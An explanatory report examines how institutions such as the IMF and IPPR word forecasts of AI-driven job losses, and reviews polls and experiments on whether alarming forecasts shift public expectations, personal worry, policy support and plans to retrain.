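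That doesn't prove either think tank picked its numbers to suit its policy, because its beliefs about AI could have come first. People who believe employers will use AI to cut staff will want rules to stop them, and people who believe displaced workers soon find other jobs will want faster adoption. The choice of scenario for the title is better evidence, because IPPR's researchers had no view on which was most likely and the press office still had to pick one.

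The explanation works less well for the IMF, whose requests hardly changed between 2024 and 2026 while its managing director's language did. It fails for the World Economic Forum, which wants employers and governments to spend more on training and could have used a bleaker headline from its own data, such as 128 million jobs displaced.

### Expecting faster AI

Some people use stronger words because they expect larger effects. The economist Daron Acemoglu speaks calmly and expects only 5 per cent of jobs to change in ten years, according to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* (2026). Anthropic's Amodei speaks of a wipe-out and thinks half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go in five years. On the panel with Georgieva in Bangkok, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the situation was worse than she had described and that he worked on "literal superintelligence". A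 month earlier, Anthropic had proposed that the leading AI firms agree on a way to pause development. Clark was talking about AI in general, not only jobs, but his strong words also match what he expects.

Anthropic's warning deserves to be taken at face value more often. The length of software tasks that leading models could complete grew from minutes to half a day in two years, and people who expected slow progress in 2024 were wrong. Anthropic does benefit when people believe its products are powerful, but a company that wanted only customers would be unlikely to ask for a pause.

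Different expectations about speed explain the gap between Amodei and Acemoglu well. They don't explain IPPR's figure of 7.9 million, which assumes AI no more capable than GPT-4. They don't explain Georgieva's "tsunami" very well either, because she called it slow-moving and wrote three days later that technological transformations "rarely happen overnight". However, the IMF's 40 per cent counts jobs by their rank relative to other jobs, so it cannot rise as AI improves. If Georgieva became more worried between 2024 and 2026 because AI had become more capable, only her choice of words could show it.

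A body can also expect rapid progress in AI without expecting a catastrophe. AI is equally capable in two of the Government Office for Science's scenarios, and in one of them unemployment is stable and pay rises.

### The case for alarm and the case against it

The argument for alarming language is that preparation takes years. A student who starts a three-year degree in autumn 2027 will look for work in 2030, when 18 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. Governments that waited until unemployment rose would act too late to help that student. In Bangkok, Fore reports, Tharman asked governments to treat weak demand for graduates as a long-term problem instead of waiting for a crisis. In Singapore, the share of graduates who found full-time work fell from 79.4 per cent in 2024 to 74.4 per cent in 2025, and graduates still looking a year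 later compete with the next cohort.

If IPPR's title had frightened the government into an effective industrial strategy, the 8 million jobs would still exist and the forecast would look wrong. It's unfair, then, to judge a warning of what will happen without action solely by whether the disaster came. But the same reasoning makes the warning impossible to refute, and anyone can use it to defend any number.

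Writers can urge people to prepare without predicting catastrophe. In *To build an AI-ready workforce, look beyond traditional universities*, Jyotishi (2026) mentions an open letter in which 16 Nobel laureates and more than 200 economists and AI researchers asked policymakers to give AI's economic impact a higher priority. He accepts that experts disagree about the scale and timing of that impact, and still argues for funding community and technical colleges. These colleges would be useful under almost any of the forecasts, so the case for funding them doesn't depend on the worst one.

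Alarming language makes forecasts sound more precise than they are. "8 million" sounds like a measurement, and Reuters' two-year deadline made a ranking of occupations sound like a timetable. Alarming language also encourages fatalism. People can't steer a tsunami, only run from it or build a wall, whereas the IMF itself says AI's effects depend on taxes, training and employers' decisions. On 16 October Georgieva compared AI to a Formula 1 car that might fly off the track and asked how to put up barriers. This is a better comparison because a car has a driver and somebody is responsible for the track, though Clark replied that AI was more like racing at night, perhaps without brakes.

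Warnings can also make people trust later ones less. In May 2024 Georgieva said there was "very little time" to get people and businesses ready, and in October 2026 she reported no apparent impact on the job market. Anyone who took the first statement literally has some reason to discount her next warning. That would be unfortunate, because the evidence of harm to young workers is much better now than in 2024. Her Davos remark, in which she named the people at risk and the reason, was as dramatic as her Zurich one and far easier to defend. IPPR's title gave neither, and a reader who wanted to prepare for the 8 million losses could not have learned from it whose jobs would go or when.

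## Do alarming forecasts change what the public expects?

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and the share who do has grown since 2024. Alarming forecasts may have contributed, but polls cannot show how much, because over the same period people also read about layoffs and started using AI themselves. Experiments can isolate the effect of a message. In those run so far, a single message often changed what people expected for the economy, but rarely how much they worried about their own jobs. Results are mixed on whether messages change people's views on policy or their personal plans.

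### What people expected in 2026

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 adults in the United States in June 2026. Its report, *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026), found that 71 per cent thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. The margin of error in 2026 was 1.8 percentage points, so chance alone would not easily produce a rise this large. Only 5 per cent expected more jobs, the same as in 2024.

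Other surveys used different wording. Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026) reports a May poll that asked people whether they agreed with a statement. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed people in three countries in late 2024. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025), a study of Latin American attitudes, cites a 2024 government survey for Britain.

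| Survey | People | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | 3,488 Americans | Whether AI will mean more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in 20 years | 71 per cent fewer, 5 per cent more |
| Verasight, May 2026 | 1,000 Americans | Agreement that "In the next ten years, AI will cause widespread job losses for American workers" | 68 per cent agree, 11 per cent disagree |
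| Battiston and colleagues, autumn 2024 | 3,304 Americans, Germans and Italians | Expected change in the number of jobs over five years because of AI | 66 per cent fewer, 24 per cent more |
| UK government, 2024 | British public | Concern about unemployment caused by AI | Over 70 per cent concerned |

These polls measure different things, though their results look alike. Pew offered respondents both a gain and a loss, while Verasight offered only a loss, and some people tend to agree with any statement a pollster reads to them. The British figure measures concern, and people can be concerned about something that probably won't happen. A CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,064 Americans in May 2026 also found that a majority expected AI to take away jobs.

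Many of these opinions may be weakly held. When Battiston and colleagues asked people to describe in their own words how AI and automation were affecting the number, quality and pay of jobs, only 37 per cent gave a pessimistic answer, and 30 per cent didn't know. Just 24 per cent knew that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction.

### How the answers have moved

Pew Research Center has asked the same general question about AI since 2021. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. The IMF published its 40 per cent figure in January 2024 and IPPR published its 8 million figure two months later, so neither can have caused the rise. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, is a more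 likely cause.

Many American and German workers were already pessimistic about technology's effect on jobs in early 2019. In a survey from that time, reported in *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024), more than half of the respondents in each country expected digital technologies to raise unemployment, and only about 10 per cent expected them to lower it. Arntz also led the OECD's 2016 estimate of jobs at risk.

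The recent change is largest among young people. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64* shows that in 2026, 73 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 61 per cent in 2024. Gallup found that 47 per cent of this age group thought AI did more harm than good in 2026, up from 36 per cent a year earlier, though that question was not specifically about jobs. CBS News found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses.

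Young Americans had reasons besides the forecasts to become more pessimistic in those two years. The payroll data showed employers hiring fewer of them for jobs exposed to AI, and a graduate who has sent out 100 applications knows the market is difficult without reading an IMF report. The polls could reflect the forecasts' influence, but they could equally reflect what young people saw happening to themselves and their friends.

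### Fewer jobs, but how many fewer?

Someone who expects AI to remove one job in 100 and someone who expects it to remove half of them would both answer "fewer" to Pew. The survey by Korinek and colleagues comes closer to a number. The polling firm Morning Consult questioned 10,980 American adults for them in August 2026. Nobody was asked how many jobs AI would remove. Instead, people answered five questions that supplied the assumptions for the researchers' economic model:

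1. When will AI be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional? The tasks ranged from routine emails to a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.
2. For what share of the tasks it can do will people regularly use AI at work?
3. Will AI do the work alone, or will workers do it with AI's help?
4. How long does a task that suits AI take with it, compared with doing the task without it?
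5. How long will a worker displaced by AI take to find a job in a new occupation?

The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, and people to use it for 40 per cent of what it could do. About half of that use would be automation. The median respondent also expected AI to cut the time a suitable task takes by a third, and a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a new kind of job, compared with three months for an ordinary job search.

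The researchers then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who had answered all five questions about 2030. The median result was a 4.2 per cent fall in cognitive employment by 2030 and overall unemployment of 4.6 per cent, close to the researchers' substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, the fall ranged from about 1 to 9 per cent. If the model correctly converts their answers into job losses, most Americans expect a noticeable loss of office jobs, but one well short of a catastrophe.

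The 4.2 per cent also depends on an assumption that the respondents had no say in. For new human tasks, the researchers used the rate in their substantial scenario, one for every four that AI automates. The median answers put the share of all work that AI automates at about 8 per cent:

0.44 × 0.40 × 0.47 = 0.083

The factors are the share of tasks AI can affect, the share of those tasks people use it for, and the share of that use that is automation. On balance, people lose about 6 per cent of tasks at the substantial scenario's rate of new tasks, 4 per cent at the modest scenario's rate, and 8 per cent with no new tasks. Someone who thinks AI will create no new work would therefore expect a larger loss than the model calculated from their answers.

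Respondents also disagreed about what AI can do today, which the median does not show. While 53 per cent said it could already write routine business emails as well as a professional, 19 per cent said it never would. About 30 per cent thought AI saved no time on a task that suited it, and 49 per cent thought it at least halved the time.

People also expect AI to affect other people's work more than their own. The median worker in a cognitive job expected AI to be able to do 27 per cent of their own work by 2030, while these workers' answers about the eight tasks implied 71 per cent for knowledge work in general. In the 2019 survey too, more than half of workers expected unemployment to rise, but only a little over a quarter were concerned about losing their own job within five years. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports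 that people in the new survey were increasingly worried about younger generations and entry-level jobs.

### Experiments with a single message

An experiment can separate a forecast's effect on public expectations from other influences. Researchers show the forecast to randomly chosen people and compare their answers with those of people who didn't see it. Layoffs and personal experience of AI affect both groups alike, so any difference beyond chance comes from the forecast.

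The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments that informed Americans about the threat automation poses to jobs, then asked them about policies. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) describes the experiments. Jeffrey (2021), in *Automation and the future of work*, surveyed 2,500 British residents and made some of them feel more vulnerable to automation. According to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Automation and the future of work*, some also read a political argument that the rich benefit from automation at workers' expense.

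Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg tested a reassuring message on 5,147 people, 3,066 in the United States and 2,081 in Germany. One group read that the latest digital technologies do "not necessarily lead to a decline in employment", because they can make firms more competitive. The text cited a study in which hours worked did not change as the use of technology grew. Another group read that skilled workers had displaced less skilled ones.

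For *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2023), Golin and Rauh asked 4,284 American workers in spring 2022 how likely they were to lose their job to automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average answer was 35 per cent. Half of the workers then saw their own answer next to the average answer that people in similar jobs had given in a 2020 survey, which was higher than some workers had guessed and lower than others had.

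Anil Menon and Zhang showed 2,440 American adults either no forecast or one of three forecasts of job losses from "transformative AI", for 2026, 2030 or 2060, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). ScienceBlog's *Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* dates the survey to March 2024, two years before the earliest of these dates.

Battiston and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read either a speech by an invented politician or no speech. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote the technology. A third speech combined the two.

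| Experiment | Message | Beliefs about the economy | Worry about own job | Support for policies | Actions or plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Automation threatens jobs | Changed | – | No clear change | – |
| Jeffrey | You are vulnerable to automation | – | – | Unchanged or lower; higher if people also read that the rich gain unfairly | – |
| Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg | Technology need not cut employment | Less worry | No clear change | No change on average | No clear change |
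| Golin and Rauh | The risk in your occupation | – | – | Higher after bad news | More would join a union; no more would retrain |
| Menon and Zhang | AI job losses by a given date | More worry | – | No change | – |
| Battiston and colleagues | Pessimistic speech | More mentions of job losses | No clear change | More want politicians to act | No more would sign a petition |

A dash means that the published results described here do not cover the outcome.

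### Beliefs about the economy

Beliefs about the economy as a whole changed most reliably. In the experiment by Arntz and colleagues, the reassuring message reduced worry about rising unemployment by a small amount, 0.15 standard deviations. If worry follows a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle to a point where about 56 per cent of people are more worried. Only people who had started out pessimistic or neutral about technology became less worried, as optimists already believed the message.

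When Menon and Zhang combined their three groups, they found that forecasts of job losses raised concern about unemployment caused by technology. The predicted date made little difference, as people who read that the losses would come in 2026 were generally no more concerned than those who read 2060. UC Merced's news article about the study, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), says that shorter timelines made people slightly more worried. Either way, a deadline such as the "two years" that Reuters attributed to Georgieva probably adds little alarm. The article's headline also does not reflect the main finding about beliefs, that the forecasts increased concern.

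In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, participants explained whether politicians should intervene. The pessimistic speech raised the share who mentioned job losses by 12.1 percentage points, while the optimistic speech lowered it by only 2.9 points. This suggests that bad news is more persuasive, but part of the difference may be repetition. Participants had to answer questions about the speech correctly and then immediately wrote down their arguments, so many may have repeated what they had just read. Most of the increase came from people who had been optimistic beforehand, as those who were already pessimistic had less room to change.

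### Worry about one's own job

General forecasts rarely make people more worried about their own jobs. Battiston and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to lose their job to automation or AI in the next five years, and none of the three speeches significantly changed the answers. Arntz and colleagues found a small, insignificant fall in worry after their reassuring message. Golin and Rauh cite an experiment by Ladreit in which information about the whole economy changed how people saw the general risk but not the risk to their own occupation.

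One reason is that the two worries have different sources. In the 2019 survey, people's worry about their own job was related to their type of work and employment situation. Their worry about general unemployment was not related to either, but in the United States it was strongly related to their politics.

Information about a worker's own occupation seems to have more effect. Arntz and colleagues cite an experiment by Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023) in which workers, on average, underestimated how automatable their occupation was. Those who were told the risk became more concerned about their professional future. A list of exposed occupations may therefore prepare people better than a national total.

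### Support for policies

People who fear automation want more help from the state, but frightening people would not necessarily make them want more. Among the workers in Golin and Rauh's survey who received no information, those with no fear of losing their job favoured an average income tax rate below 15 per cent, while those certain of losing it favoured a rate of about a third. In the experiment, learning that the risk was 100 percentage points higher than one had thought raised the preferred rate by only 1.9 points. Most of the difference between fearful and confident workers must therefore come from something else, such as income, politics or insecurity at work.

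Learning that their occupation's risk was at least 50 points higher than they had estimated led workers to want an average income tax rate 4 points higher and a much larger universal basic income. But few people received such bad news. On average, the number they saw was only about 2 points above their own estimate. The results were similar whether the researchers attributed the number to economists at Oxford or to people in similar jobs, so citing experts added little.

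General warnings mostly failed to change support for specific policies. In Zhang's experiments, raising awareness of automation did not increase support for policies that prepare workers for it. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people kept their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was the bigger threat to jobs. The forecasts that Menon and Zhang showed participants did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

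Battiston and colleagues found a clearer effect on a vaguer question. Asked "Should politicians intervene on automation/AI?", 64 per cent of people who had read no speech said yes. The pessimistic speech raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. When participants chose among specific policies, support for regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly, and by similar amounts, after all three speeches. Support for a tax on robots, however, was significantly higher after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one.

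Jeffrey's results help to explain this pattern. Britons who felt more vulnerable to automation did not want more redistribution, and some wanted less. Support rose only when they also read an argument that made the resulting inequality seem unfair, and it rose most among the better educated. People can draw opposite conclusions about policy from a large number of lost jobs. Arntz and colleagues found that reactions to good news differed too. Their reassuring message reduced support for government help among optimists but raised it somewhat among people with neutral views, so the average did not change.

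IPPR used its 8 million figure to argue for an industrial strategy. Its warning may have convinced more people that the government should do something, but these experiments give little reason to think that it won support for IPPR's own proposals.

### Training, unions and petitions

Forecasters often say they want people to prepare, but most of these experiments found no increase in plans to do so. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, even very bad news about an occupation did not make workers more likely to say they would retrain or change occupation, but it did make them 9.3 points more likely to say they would join a union. Seeking protection in their current job is understandable if they didn't know which other jobs would be safe.

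Arntz and colleagues also found no average change in people's willingness to train, switch occupation or accept lower pay if unemployed. They entered every participant in a lottery with a real $1,000 prize and asked them to decide in advance how much of it to give to charities for digital education, food banks or poor children's schooling. The reassuring message did not change the donations.

In the experiment by Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, by contrast, workers who learned how automatable their occupation was became more willing to take part in further training, by about five points among those in highly automatable occupations. The results may differ because Lergetporer and the others told workers about a risk they tended to underestimate, while Golin and Rauh passed on other workers' guesses, which were on average close to what people already thought.

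Stated plans are also a poor guide to behaviour. Battiston and colleagues asked participants whether they would sign one of three real petitions on Change.org, then gave them a link at the end of the survey. About 43 per cent said they would sign, but only around 3 per cent did. The pessimistic speech had no significant effect on willingness to sign, and the other two reduced it by about 3 points. If stated plans to retrain are equally unreliable, a five-point increase might lead very few extra people to take courses. None of these experiments tracked whether participants enrolled in training or chose a different subject to study.

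### Why the experiments may understate the effect

The effect of one message seems to fade quickly. Battiston and colleagues contacted 2,991 of their participants again about two months later, and by then the speeches had no detectable effect on whether people wanted politicians to act or on their support for any policy. The follow-up included only about a quarter of the original sample, so it could have missed a small lasting effect. Arntz and colleagues questioned 2,225 of their American participants again after four weeks but could not tell whether the effect had lasted, possibly because the comparison group had picked up similar information in the meantime.

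The public, however, hears about AI and jobs every week from many sources, and this repetition could sustain an effect that would otherwise fade. A survey that shows each person one text cannot measure this.

The comparison groups had also heard alarming forecasts before the experiments began. Each experiment therefore measures the effect of one more message on people who were already fairly pessimistic, and that effect could be small even if earlier messages had a large one. A short reassuring text reduced worry in 2019, which suggests that many people had mostly heard alarming forecasts. Arntz and colleagues point out that this could be because public debate was one-sided or because people chose sources that confirmed their views.

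Another weakness is that Zhang, Jeffrey, Arntz and colleagues, and Golin and Rauh all collected their data before ChatGPT came out, when most people had never used AI that could write a report. A worker who has since watched a chatbot do part of her job may react differently to the same forecast. Battiston and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the core task they perform most often. The videos changed support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

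### What the polls cannot separate

Personal experience of AI is closely tied to worry about it. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a survey of Claude users, found more concern about displacement among workers in exposed jobs and those early in their careers. People whose work AI sped up most were also more concerned. Seeing what AI can do may have been enough to worry them, without any forecast. But the respondents all use one company's product, and people who avoid AI may fear it for different reasons.

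*Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, an analysis by the American think tank Economic Innovation Group, attributes about 47 per cent of workers' worry about AI and the labour market to a group of pessimistic beliefs, 37 to 38 per cent to their use of AI, and 16 to 17 per cent to characteristics such as income and politics. The beliefs could come from forecasts, but also from colleagues, films or a manager's announcement. A pessimistic belief about AI is also so similar to a worry about AI that one hardly explains the other.

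Pew's seven-point rise between 2024 and 2026 has the same problem. Those two years brought alarming forecasts, but also job cuts that employers blamed on AI, a harder market for young people in jobs exposed to AI, and much more capable AI. Pollsters could begin to separate these causes by questioning the same people shortly before and after a widely reported forecast and comparing those who had heard of it with those who had not, but people who follow such news probably differ from those who don't.
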